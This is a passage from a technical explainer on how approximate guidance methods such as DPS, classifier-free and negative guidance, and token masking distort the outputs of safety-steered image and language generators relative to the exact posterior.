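h(x_t) ≈ L(x̂) + ½ · (curvature of L at x̂) · (variance of the candidates),

where in many dimensions the last product becomes a sum over directions. Where L curves downwards, as at the top of a hill, the plug-in estimate is too high. Where L curves upwards, it is too low. In the gunman example the curvature is −1.6 and the variance is 1 − m², which accounts for the whole error, 0.8 at m = 0.

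DPS works particularly badly with a yes-or-no likelihood. The plug-in estimate can only be 0 or 1, while the true h is the share of candidates that are safe. The estimate is also constant on either side of the boundary between safe and unsafe, so its gradient there is zero and DPS doesn't steer. A developer who wants hard conditioning would have to give DPS a smoothed version of the judge, which changes the target.

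### Allowing for the spread with a Gaussian

An obvious improvement is to allow a nonzero spread. *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2023) describes ΠGDM, which replaces the distribution of finished images with a Gaussian centred on x̂, with the same standard deviation r_t in every direction. If the measurement is linear, y = Hx₀ + noise, and the noise is Gaussian, the average then has an exact formula. ΠGDM scores the mismatch between y and Hx̂ as DPS does, but with a noise covariance of σ²I + r_t²HHᵀ instead of σ²I. While much of the image is still undecided, r_t is large and a mismatch has little effect. As r_t shrinks, the measurement's influence rises to its full strength.

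The user must choose r_t. According to Geyfman and colleagues, the typical choice is r_t² = b²/(a² + b²), which is correct if the prior is standard normal. Boys and colleagues (2024) instead use the actual covariance of the clean images, computed from the derivative of the score. Burns and Fridovich-Keil note that this makes the approximation exact for any Gaussian prior with a linear measurement, although the full matrix takes a lot of computation and users often simplify it.

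A safety judge is not a linear measurement, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Loss-Guided Diffusion (Song and colleagues, 2023) draws samples from the Gaussian instead and averages their ratings. But these samples are the blurred average image plus random variation, and most of them resemble neither of the finished pictures. In the gunman example, they would look like double exposures with static added. Drawing more samples makes the average rating more precise, but it doesn't make the samples look more like the finished pictures.

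### Why more computation does not help

Geyfman and colleagues prove that the plug-in estimate is wrong in general. Their Theorem 4.1 applies to any non-constant likelihood with a nontrivial maximum at some output the prior can produce. For any such likelihood, at every intermediate noise level, the plug-in estimate differs from h for some noisy image x_t. Intuitively, h averages the likelihood over varied outputs, so it stays below the highest likelihood that any one of them attains, but the plug-in estimate can reach that maximum when x̂ is itself an output that attains it.

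Whether DPS makes an error depends on the likelihood. If outputs were numbers between 0 and 1 and the likelihood of each were the number itself, the average likelihood would equal the likelihood of the average, and DPS would make no error. But a realistic safety score is very unlikely to be a linear function of the pixels.

For the Gaussian variant, Geyfman and colleagues give a counterexample (Example 4.2) rather than a general theorem. The prior consists of two equal humps with variance 1, centred at μ and −μ, and the likelihood is a single hump centred at 0. At every noise level, the variant gives the wrong value for some x_t. With μ = 3 and a likelihood of variance 1, one can calculate the error at the start of sampling, when x_t is nearly pure noise. The true average likelihood is low because few outputs lie near 0. The plug-in estimate is about 13 times too high. The Gaussian estimate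 is 9.5 times too high because it places a single hump in the gap between the prior's two humps.

More computation can't remove errors of this kind. With smaller steps, the sampler follows the wrong gradient more accurately, and with more samples from the Gaussian, the estimate converges to the wrong average. Geyfman and colleagues tested this on five inference problems with known posteriors. They trained a classifier to tell a method's samples from true posterior samples, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With its best settings, DPS scored between 0.63 and 0.998, and Loss-Guided Diffusion between 0.56 and 0.89. Neither method generally improved with more computation.

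DPS scored 0.63 even on the easiest problem, which had a Gaussian prior and likelihood. Loss-Guided Diffusion scored 0.62, although a Gaussian is the right shape for that problem. The formula for r_t assumes a prior variance of 1, but the variance here was 0.1.

### An exact formula for the bias

Porteous and colleagues show which outputs DPS will produce too often by comparing two sequences of distributions. A proof that an estimate is wrong somewhere does not identify those outputs.

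At each noise level, DPS follows the score of a density proportional to p(x_t) · L(x̂). With no noise left, x̂ is the image itself, so this density is the true posterior. At full noise, the density is the pure-noise distribution from which every diffusion sampler starts. Since both the beginning and the end of the path are correct, one might expect DPS to arrive at the posterior.

It doesn't, because a sampler can only move images. Movement alone turns each density on the path into the next when h is exact, but with the plug-in estimate, some regions would also need to gain copies of images and others to lose some. Porteous and colleagues call the required rate of gain or loss the reaction term. DPS leaves it out, and the resulting errors accumulate.

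Their Theorem 1 adds them up exactly. The true posterior equals the distribution of DPS output multiplied by a weight ω(x), so DPS produces an image 1/ω(x) times as often as it should. To find 1/ω for a finished image, one adds noise to it gradually, as in training, and records the reaction term c at every noise level. One then sums c along the way, takes the exponential and averages over many such noisy histories. (A further factor for the starting noise is close to 1 if the noising runs for long enough.)

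The formula for c can be rewritten to include the negative of L's curvature at x̂, multiplied by the square of the candidates' covariance and divided by L(x̂). The regions where L curves upwards and the plug-in estimate is too low therefore also make DPS produce too few images.

Suppose the measurement is linear with Gaussian noise. Let α be its precision (one divided by the noise variance), and let r be the mismatch between a finished image and the measurement. The theorem then implies that 1/ω is roughly proportional to exp(−α² rᵀKr), where K measures how strongly x̂ responds to small changes in the noisy image, summed over noise levels. Multiplying the posterior by this factor is equivalent to replacing the precision α with α + 2α²K.

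DPS therefore treats the measurement as less noisy than it is. If α is 0.4 and K is 1, the precision rises to 0.72, as if the noise variance were 1.4 instead of 2.5. In safety steering, this would be like using a smaller beta than the developer chose, or asking for the approval of additional judges. But K differs from image to image, so the developer can't undo the effect by raising beta.

### Two groups of outputs, one of them nearly lost

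Porteous and colleagues tested the theorem on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The prior consists of two clouds of points in a plane, centred at heights 5.5 and −5.5. The lower cloud holds 81 percent of the points and the upper cloud 19 percent. The reward is −0.2 times the square of the height, so it is highest for points near height zero.

The upper cloud's height has a variance of 1.5, compared with 0.3 for the lower cloud, and more of its points are close to zero. Its average likelihood is about four times that of the lower cloud, which cancels the prior's higher weight on the lower cloud. In 100,000 draws from the true posterior, 50.1 percent of points belong to the upper cloud and 49.9 percent to the lower.

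DPS put 99.07 percent of the points in the upper cloud and 0.93 percent in the lower. Porteous and colleagues gave DPS the exact score of the prior, so an imperfect network can't have caused this split. A numerical solution of the equation behind Theorem 1 predicted 99.05 and 0.95 percent. DPS also shifted the points within each cloud towards height zero, as expected of a sampler that gives the measurement too much weight.

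DPS almost lost the lower cloud, which the prior produced four times in five. Its posterior points lie around −4.9, further from the ideal height than those of the upper cloud, which lie around 3.4. A similar failure in safety steering would lose outputs that are common and acceptable but not rated highest by the judge. For example, if someone asks for pictures of a hospital, most of the prior's images might show surgery and get middling ratings, while the rest show corridors and waiting rooms, some of which get very high ratings. The posterior could easily be split evenly between the two groups. A sampler with the bias of this experiment would return corridors and waiting rooms 99 times in 100, and checking only whether each image was safe would not reveal the problem.

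Which safe outputs disappear depends on the shape of the likelihood. In the experiment, the likelihood falls off on both sides of an ideal value, and DPS neglects outputs far from that value. Many classifiers instead produce a probability along an S-shaped curve that bends upwards below 0.5 and downwards above it. If the classifier's input varies smoothly with the image, the formula for c suggests that DPS would neglect images rated below 0.5. If the classifier is well calibrated, three in ten images rated 0.3 are harmless. These might well include anatomical drawings and news photographs from wars. The exact posterior would keep some of them, while DPS might keep almost none.

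### Tests with more kinds of problem

Burns and Fridovich-Keil examined DPS and the Gaussian variants on a wider range of small problems. They replaced the prior with many samples from it, which made the posterior easy to compute. Each sample gets a weight proportional to its likelihood, and the noisy posterior at any noise level is a weighted sum of Gaussians around the samples. This let them see where a sampler departs from the correct posterior during generation, as well as where it ends up.

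Contrary to a common belief, these methods can fail even when the measurement is linear and the posterior has only one mode, meaning one group of likely outputs. In tests that met both conditions but used a prior with several modes, the Gaussian variants returned outputs from modes of the prior that the measurement had ruled out. Burns and Fridovich-Keil trace this to an overestimate of the spread. Some samples drift far from the region that fits the measurement, and there the prior's score dominates, so the sampler behaves almost as if it had no guidance. They warn that in magnetic resonance imaging, this failure could produce a tumour-free picture from measurements of a tumour.

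In safety steering, this failure would be worse than a loss of variety, because the modes the judge rules out are the unsafe ones. An approximation that accounts for the spread can therefore correct DPS's overconfidence and still let through outputs that DPS would have blocked.

With nonlinear measurements, which are closer to a safety judge, Burns and Fridovich-Keil could test only DPS. In some problems it missed modes of the posterior, and in others it produced outputs from modes of the prior that the posterior excludes. When it found the right modes, it often gave them the wrong weights. In one case the posterior was a single point, and DPS gave that point too little weight and spread the rest over outputs that didn't fit the measurement. Adjusting the guidance strength improved several results, but not all.

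They also point out that a learned score may be inaccurate where DPS uses it. DPS passes through noisy images that are improbable under the prior, and a network trained on noisy versions of real images sees few examples like these. Tests with an exact score can't reveal this problem.

The evidence on large image models is thinner, because nobody knows their true posteriors. In *Posterior sampling via Langevin dynamics based on generative priors*, Purohit, Repasky and colleagues (2024) compared repeated restorations of the same damaged bedroom photographs. Their own method varied the lighting, window style and wall pattern, while DPS produced less variety. They say DPS mostly yields point estimates, meaning a single best answer. Their results fit the theory, but they were comparing DPS with a method they had developed, and without a known posterior the comparison can't establish how much variety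 is correct.

### The case for steering this way

DPS remains a standard baseline, partly because its plug-in estimate improves during sampling as fewer finished images remain possible. In the gunman example, the estimate is 0.9 when both images are equally likely. It falls to 0.39 when one of them has a probability of 0.9, and to 0.13 when that probability reaches 0.99, close to the true value of 0.1. Geyfman and colleagues accept the estimate for this late phase, when the remaining candidates are close together relative to the scale on which the reward curves. But by then the kind of image is usually settled, and the estimate is least reliable before that happens.

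DPS and its relatives also produce good pictures that match what the user asked for. *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* reports results comparable to those of models trained for a single task, such as enlarging small photographs, filling in missing parts or repairing heavy JPEG compression. Geyfman and colleagues reconstructed images of black holes from radio-telescope data and measured how closely each reconstruction matched the true image. DPS reached 25.86 decibels and the best method, their own, reached 26.10. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation between images, which was almost 4. Loss-Guided Diffusion reached only 21.22, even though it allows for the spread.

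None of these scores measures whether repeated samples have the right proportions, but for many purposes that doesn't matter. Geyfman and colleagues consider calibrated uncertainty essential in science, but say that people who generate natural images usually care more about high reward and good quality. A developer who wants an image generator to avoid gore may likewise be willing to lose some borderline pictures.

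But a developer who wants a stricter filter can choose a smaller beta and get a known target. DPS is stricter by an amount that nobody chose and that varies between images, and in cases like the gunman it errs towards the unsafe output. It also lacks exact sampling's guaranteed 1/Z limit on overlooked harms. Under exact sampling, a harm that the judge gives the top rating already reaches that limit, so DPS exceeds it wherever it produces such images more often than the posterior does.

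## Guidance strength and steering away from unsafe content

Lowering beta makes filtering stricter by raising the safety likelihood L to a higher power. Users of image generators usually try to do this by multiplying the guidance term by a factor gamma (γ), the guidance strength. The two methods' gradients match for finished images, because the gradient of log L^γ is γ times the gradient of log L. During generation they generally differ, sometimes by a lot at commonly used strengths.

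### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. They trained a classifier to recognise a label c, such as "dog", at every noise level, and added its gradient to the prior's score. Because the classifier is trained on noisy images, it estimates the intermediate likelihood, which is the probability that the clean image behind x_t has the label. This avoids the plug-in error of DPS but requires training a classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports a small gain from giving less weight to the classifier's most confident predictions. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 5.34 to 5.28.

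Ho and Salimans later removed the separate classifier. In their classifier-free guidance, one network learns to denoise images both with a prompt and with an empty one. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(c | x_t) is the difference between the two scores, so the sampler can follow

guided score = score without prompt + γ · (score with prompt − score without prompt).

When the guidance strength γ is 0, the prompt has no effect, and when γ is 1, the model generates from the ordinary conditional distribution. Larger values extrapolate beyond that distribution. Stable Diffusion image generators commonly use γ = 7.5.

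Users raise γ to get better-looking images that follow the prompt more closely. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) review how a measure of individual image quality keeps improving as γ rises, while FID, which also reflects variety, is best at small values of γ. According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), values above 1 often reduce diversity and oversaturate colours.

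### Why multiplying the gradient misses the target

The intended target is p(x) · L(x)^γ, rescaled to sum to one. To sample it, the guidance needs the average of L^γ over the finished images that x_t could become. Multiplying the gradient by γ is instead equivalent to averaging L first and then raising the result to the power γ. Geyfman and colleagues show in Theorem 4.3 that these two quantities differ at every intermediate noise level, for any positive γ other than 1 and any non-constant likelihood.

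Suppose one noisy image can only turn into pictures rated 0.6, while another is equally likely to become a picture rated 1.0 or one rated 0.2. Both have an average rating of 0.6, and with γ = 4 the fourth power of that average is 0.13. The average of the fourth powers is 0.13 for the first image but 0.50 for the second. An exact sampler would give the second nearly four times the weight, because it may still become the top-rated picture and later steps can steer it there. Multiplied guidance gives them equal weight, so it undervalues noisy images whose final rating is still uncertain.

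The theorem compares values, but a sampler uses only gradients, so the guidance can be right even when the values differ. This is true if the prior is Gaussian and the log-likelihood is linear, because the two quantities then differ by a constant factor, but safety judges for images are much more complex than that.

This error is separate from the plug-in error and remains even if the sampler uses the exact h. Classifier-free guidance has it too, since the difference between its two scores gives only the gradient for γ = 1. Geyfman and colleagues conclude that getting the right gradient would require a conditional model of the sharpened target. Pfrommer and colleagues credit Du and colleagues (2023) with first noticing the mismatch. They also cite Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), who show that under guidance, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces a different distribution from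 one that doesn't, and neither distribution is the target.

### A target that does not depend on gamma

Multiplying the guidance gradient by γ differs from raising the finished image's likelihood to the power γ. If that likelihood is 1 for safe images and 0 for unsafe ones, raising it to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so hard conditioning has the same target at every positive γ. The likelihood at an intermediate step is a fraction, the share of possible finished images that are safe, and multiplying its gradient by γ does change the output.

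The main case in *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) is data that lie in two separate intervals on a line, mirror images of each other around zero. Suppose the left interval is unsafe and all points in the right one are equally safe. The correct output is then the prior restricted to the right interval. The paper proves that, as γ grows, a deterministic sampler instead puts almost all its output near the end of that interval farthest from the unsafe data.

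This happens because the two intervals blur together at high noise levels, so the share of safe candidates keeps rising with distance from the unsafe side. Strong guidance exaggerates this slope and pushes the noisy image too far. For example, someone who asks for a beach scene might get an empty beach instead of people in swimsuits, even if the judge considers both entirely safe.

Their second case is a mixture of two overlapping normal distributions with variance 1, centred at 1 and −1, and the sampler steers towards the one centred at 1. Here the likelihood is graded, so the target does move outward as γ rises, but only about as fast as the logarithm of γ, while the sampler's output moves about as fast as the square root of γ. Solving their equation numerically for γ = 7.5 gives a median output of about 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the target, and only about 4 percent of the target lies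 beyond 3.1. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later theory that finds a similar inflation in more general mixtures and uses it to explain oversaturated colours.

So far the score has been exact, but with a learned score, strong guidance can also produce broken images. In the two-interval case, the noisy image first swings out past the edge of the data, where a learned score tends to be unreliable, and then returns. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for any nonzero level of error, there are cases in which a large enough γ leaves almost every output outside the range of the data. In these cases, the γ needed grows extremely slowly as the error shrinks, so a more accurate network offers little protection. Their rule of thumb is to use the highest strength at which the path doesn't swing out and come back.

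The same mismatch occurs with discrete data. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds, in a small example with two coordinates, that the output distribution differs from the tilted target at every guidance strength above that of plain conditional sampling.

Pfrommer and colleagues doubt that these examples describe real image generators. In the examples, the unconditional model covers both groups and the condition picks one. In practice, they argue, the unconditional model is cruder than the conditional one. They therefore represent the unconditional model by a single Gaussian and the conditional model by a mixture of several, and solve for the guided distribution exactly. Guidance multiplies each peak's distance from the centre by γ. It also favours images close to the one the sampler makes when the starting noise is exactly zero, although this effect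 is limited.

The test of this prediction used FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, with 512 starting noises at each guidance strength γ. At γ = 1, the images for each prompt split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As γ rose, the version that the model produces from near-zero starting noise became more common, but the other did not disappear. The prompts did not specify either version, so a closer match to the prompt can't explain the shift.

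### Hard constraints and stopping early

In an inverse problem, a measurement with almost no noise acts as a hard constraint, because the output has to match it nearly exactly. DPS oscillates near such constraints, and Porteous and colleagues attribute this to how the original algorithm sets its guidance strength. It divides the guidance by the current mismatch with the measurement, so the guidance stays about the same size however close the image is to matching. It also doesn't reduce the guidance when the sampler takes smaller steps. With a standard schedule of 1,000 steps, this amounts to weighting each image by exp(−18,000 · α · mismatch), where α is a setting between 0.2 and 1.

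In the same way, a point on a line that starts at 0.03 and always moves 0.1 towards zero goes to −0.07, back to 0.03 and so on indefinitely. Smaller sampling steps would not help DPS, since the size of each push doesn't depend on them. Porteous and colleagues steered a model of handwritten digits towards the digit 3 and found that its last few images alternated like this. They suggest implicit updates, which calculate each push from where it will end instead of where it starts.

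Practitioners more often turn guidance off before the end and let the unsteered model finish the image. By Theorem 2 of Porteous and colleagues, the output distribution is then the prior multiplied by a new weight. The weight of a finished image is the average of the weights that the guided phase gave to noisy versions of it, at the noise level where guidance stopped. Two finished images that look alike under that much noise therefore get almost the same weight, even if only one satisfies the constraint.

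Early stopping thus weakens hard conditioning even when the guidance up to that point is exact. Suppose that, at the stopping point, half of the prior's noisy images are certain to end up safe and the other half have a 50 percent chance. The unsteered model then produces 25 percent unsafe images. Exact guidance up to the stopping point makes the first group twice as common as the second, which lowers the unsafe share to 17 percent. Continuing the guidance to the end would lower it to zero.

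How much this matters depends on when the unsafe feature forms. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* shows predicted images in which a celebrity is already recognisable at step 10 of 50, so late stopping would do little harm in that case. A small symbol on someone's clothing might form much later.

### The right weight for "not unsafe"

Image models handle negation badly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s without a mustache, which almost always produces a mustache. Many image generators therefore accept a second, negative prompt. They compute the score for the unwanted content and push away from it with a constant strength λ:

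guided score = ordinary score − λ · (score for unwanted content − ordinary score)

Let p be the probability that x_t will become an unwanted image. The bracket is the gradient of log p, so this formula aims at the prior divided by p^λ. That is not the same as conditioning on the absence of the content, which requires the gradient of log(1 − p). By the chain rule,

gradient of log(1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] · gradient of log p.

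The correct weight therefore depends on how likely the unwanted content is at that point. It is about 0.01 when p is 0.01, 1 when p is 0.5, and 9 when p is 0.9. A constant weight of 1 pushes a probably harmless image (p = 0.01) about 100 times too hard, and a probably harmful one (p = 0.9) with only a ninth of the correct strength. Raising λ helps with harmful images but distorts harmless ones even more. Koulischer and colleagues add that the bracketed term tends to grow with distance from the unwanted content, so the push can be strongest on images unrelated to it.

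Their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, estimates p during generation. It starts p at an assumed share of unwanted images. After each step, it updates p by Bayes' rule, based on whether the new noisy image is closer to the prediction of the model of unwanted content or to that of the ordinary model. On a one-dimensional mixture, guidance with the exact p gives the same result as conditioning on the wanted groups, whereas constant negative guidance fails completely.

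On images, p is only an estimate. The method rescales the evidence from each step, adds a small offset and keeps p within fixed limits. When p is near 1, small errors in it change the weight a lot, because the weight rises from 9 at p = 0.9 to 99 at p = 0.99. Setting the method's overall strength to any value other than 1 brings back the problem in Theorem 4.3.

Koulischer and colleagues removed single classes from models of handwritten digits and of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They counted the remaining images of the forbidden class and measured how evenly the other classes appeared. When very few forbidden images remained, the dynamic method kept the other classes more balanced and had a better FID than both constant negative prompting and an earlier method, Safe Latent Diffusion. Both comparisons used 10,240 generated images or a similar automated count, and neither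 used human ratings.

Their test on Stable Diffusion was much smaller, with five prompts. For an English breakfast, they used "an egg" as a related negative prompt and a skyline as an unrelated one. With the unrelated prompt, the dynamic method left the picture nearly unchanged, while the constant method altered details such as a teacup. They did not use an object detector to check that the unwanted objects were gone.

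### Safety experiments on image models

*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* detects unsafe content with a model that needs no special training, either CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, or a vision-language model prompted to classify whether the image contains nudity. At each step, the model estimates the probability p that the predicted clean image is unsafe. If p is above 0.5, the sampler adds fresh noise and moves against the gradient of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), with a strength proportional to p.

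This rule is better than the target formula in the same paper, which divides the prior by a power of p. The gradient of log(1 − p) is −p times the gradient of the log-odds, so a strength proportional to p is correct for "not unsafe". The method still relies on the plug-in estimate, and its cut-off removes all guidance just below p = 0.5, where the correct strength is still nearly half its maximum.

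The experiments used four sets of prompts that attackers designed or selected to produce nudity, and a separate detector counted the unsafe images. FID was computed on images generated from 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, and lower is better.

| Model and judge | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unsteered | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 20.50 |
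| with CLIP | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 20.73 |
| with vision-language model | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 21.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unsteered | 70.1% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 57.0% | 29.04 |
| with CLIP | 22.4% | 21.5% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 56.26 |

On the older model, steering blocked most of the attacks and barely changed ordinary pictures. It raised the time per image from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model. On Stable Diffusion 3, FID almost doubled, which the paper describes as slight degradation. Since the method acts only when p exceeds 0.5, the judge probably wrongly flagged many harmless pictures. The images still matched their captions nearly as well as before, so measuring caption match alone would have missed most of the change.

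Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of always-on steering. They compared methods that shift a network's internal activations instead of its score. On Infinity, an image generator that works token by token, one such method cut unsafe images from 32 percent to zero, but its pictures for harmless prompts were essentially noise, with a CLIP score of 0.07 instead of 0.33. The unsafe share alone is therefore not enough to rank these methods. When they restricted the method to activations that resembled those from unsafe prompts, the CLIP score rose to 0.16 and the unsafe share to 2.6 percent. Their own method, which also learns to leave safe activations unchanged, reached a CLIP score of 0.32 with 4.8 percent unsafe images.

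Even well-timed guidance needs a meaningful safety score. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a score can rank images correctly and still distort the output. In their two-dimensional example, the true probability of safety falls with distance d from an ideal point as exp(−d²/2). They compare it with a score of exp(−d⁴/2), which ranks all points in the same order. The two are equal at a distance of 1, but at a distance of 2 the second is about 400 times smaller. Guidance with the second score ended further from the correct posterior. Part of this error comes from the score itself, because even a perfect sampler using it would sample from the wrong distribution.

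Their alternative, Safe Text Embedding Guidance, changes the prompt's numerical representation instead of the image. At each step, it rates the predicted clean image and moves the representation in the direction that raises the rating. The image model then denoises as if it had received a slightly different prompt. This method was less sensitive to the shape of the score in the two-dimensional example, but it doesn't sample the judge's posterior either. Na and colleagues show that, for small changes, it corresponds to a different safety likelihood, which depends on how the image model responds to the prompt.

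The real safety score for nudity is minus the summed confidence of a detector called NudeNet, and the score for violence is minus the image's CLIP match with a description of violence. Neither score is a probability. On 95 nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, guidance raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in which NudeNet found no nudity from 8 percent to between 79 and 92 percent, depending on the settings. Safe Latent Diffusion reached 76 percent and changed the images more. But NudeNet was used both to guide the new method and to evaluate the results, which favours that method.

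The violence test avoids this overlap because GPT-4o graded the images. On 250 prompts, the strictest setting reported raised the share of images rated safe from 11 to 70 percent for FLUX, from 12 to 68 percent for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 4 to 77 percent for Stable Diffusion XL.

Na and colleagues also compared the side effects of nudity removal on 3,000 images generated from everyday captions. Guiding the image directly with the same kind of score raised FID from 23.2 to 26.9, while guiding the prompt lowered it to 22.0. Prompt guidance slightly reduced the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, from 32.0 to 31.1. It also raised memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or 23 with lower-precision arithmetic, because the gradient has to pass back through the image model to the prompt.

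## Steering text one token at a time

A language model picks each token from a finite list, so a sampler can multiply each candidate's probability by a weight and rescale the results to sum to one, without the gradients that image guidance relies on. If the weights are right, the finished texts follow the posterior exactly. But the right weights are hard to compute, so developers use others that take less compute, and these can greatly change the mixture of finished texts.

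### The exact rule

For text, the rule for steering a generator step by step becomes

p*(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · h(prefix + token) / h(prefix)

The prefix is the text so far, and h is the intermediate likelihood. Since h(prefix) is the same for every candidate token, the sampler doesn't need to compute it. It can multiply p · h for each candidate and rescale the products to sum to 1.

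Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues give a short proof of the rule in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025). Under the posterior, all the texts that begin with a given prefix have a total probability of p(prefix) · h(prefix) / Z. Dividing the total for the prefix plus one more token by the total for the prefix alone gives the rule. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same rule for hard conditioning, where h is the probability that the base model will finish the text validly, which the paper calls the survival probability.

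With the right h, this method takes far less computation than rejection sampling. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the base model has a one-in-three chance of writing a forbidden token at each position. A draft then passes with probability (2/3)^1000, so rejection sampling would need about 10^176 drafts for each text it keeps. The exact rule produces a valid text in a single pass.

Developers usually can't compute h exactly, so they estimate it. Two well-known methods are FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) and controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2024). Rohatgi and colleagues cite both as methods that reweight tokens with a learned value function. To train that function, developers have the base model write many texts and a judge rate each finished text. A network then learns to predict the final rating from a prefix. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average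 rating of texts that begin with that prefix, which is h, so a flexible enough network with unlimited data would learn the right weights. Real networks fall short of this, and many steering methods don't try to estimate h at all.

### Masking forbidden tokens

The simplest substitute for h is a mask. In this method, called locally constrained decoding, the sampler gives probability zero at each step to every token after which no valid text is possible, and rescales the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial services such as OpenAI's API use it widely, for example to make output fit JSON, a standard format for structured data. The mask replaces h with 1 wherever h is above zero, so it gives a token that almost always leads to a dead end the same weight as one that never does.

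As an example of the resulting bias, suppose the base model generates three bits, each with a fair coin flip, and the string must contain exactly one 1. The three valid strings are equally likely under the base model, so each should have a posterior probability of 1/3.

| String | Base model | Masking | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
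| The five others | 5/8 | 0 | 0 |

Both values of the first bit can still lead to a valid string, so the mask leaves each at 1/2. If the first bit is 1, the mask forces the other two to be 0, so the string 100 makes up half of the output. The exact rule weights each value of the first bit by the probability that the remaining flips will complete a valid string. That probability is 1/4 after a 1, because both remaining flips must come up 0, and 1/2 after a 0, because exactly one must come up 1. With these weights, the first bit has the correct 1/3 chance of being 1.

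Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a general formula for the bias. At each step, let α be the total probability that the base model assigns to the allowed tokens. Masking then produces a valid text with probability

p(text) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T)

The posterior divides every valid text's probability by the same constant, Z, whereas masking divides it by a product that varies from text to text. This product is smallest where the base model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens, so masking favours texts in which it blocked the model's most likely continuation most often. For the string 100, the product is 1 · ½ · ½ = ¼, and for the other two strings it is ½.

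Masking can inflate a string's probability by an arbitrarily large factor. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) considers two-letter strings of A and B in which only AA is forbidden. If the base model picks each letter with equal probability, masking gives AB a probability of 1/2 instead of the correct 1/3. If the model still picks the first letter evenly but writes B after A only once in 10,000 times, the correct probability of AB falls to about 1/10,000, but masking still gives it 1/2.

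*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a programming assistant. A user of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model gives 57.44 percent probability to matrix_rank, a function name that no longer exists in the user's version. It gives 19.21 percent to the correct name, linalg.matrix_rank, and 0.20 percent to matrix_power, a valid function that does something else. The mask can't block the first token, "matrix", because matrix_power also starts with it. Two tokens later, the model gives 99.59 percent probability to "rank", which the mask forbids, so the sampler usually has to write "power". The wrong function comes out 57.70 percent of the time.

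If the sampler removed matrix_rank and rescaled everything else in proportion, its output would start with "matrix" 0.55 percent of the time, compared with 60.46 percent under masking. Masking also breaks the safety guarantee of exact sampling, which can make no output more than 1/Z times as common as it was in the prior. The two valid names alone account for 19.4 percent of the prior, so 1/Z is at most 5.2, but masking made matrix_power almost 290 times as common.

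That matters for safety because the judge wrongly accepts some of the rare texts that masking promotes. Melcer and colleagues asked a language model to write short texts without a given vowel. When they enforced the rule by masking, an account of early AI research without the letter "a" included "investiging computionl modeles". They also had human raters check whether outputs followed the intent of the rule, since a text can pass an automatic check by using a Cyrillic letter that looks like the banned one. In a similar test by Rohatgi and colleagues, only 6 of 10,000 unsteered drafts avoided the letter "e", and masking produced a story about someone who wants to buy "two hamburgars". A mask on harmful words could promote misspellings and code words in the same way.

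Masking doesn't guarantee that the finished text is valid. Dang and colleagues point out that a JSON generator can keep opening new brackets until it runs out of tokens, since each bracket could still be closed in a longer text. On function-calling tasks with a limit of 128 tokens, between 95 and 99 percent of outputs met the required format with masking. Also blocking every token that leaves too little room to finish raised this to 100 percent and took hardly any extra time, but this method still doesn't account for how probable the valid endings are.

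### How much masking distorts real output

Formats and grammars are useful for measuring this bias because a program can decide exactly which texts are valid, so the target is unambiguous. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested masking on Mistral-7B, an open language model, by having it write formulas in 14 small grammars and SQL database queries for four questions. For each task, they drew 1,000 unsteered outputs, kept the valid ones and compared how the posterior and the masked sampler divide probability among them.

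The forward KL divergence, from the posterior to the masked sampler, ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 on the grammars, with an average of 0.16, and from 0.060 to 0.418 on the SQL questions. For comparison, it is 0.06 in the three-bit example and 0.47 in another example that Özgü and colleagues discuss, where masking produces one of 17 equally likely strings half the time. The distortion can be negligible or severe, depending on the grammar. These measurements may be too low because they cover only valid texts that the model wrote in 1,000 attempts, so they miss any probability that masking moved to rarer ones.

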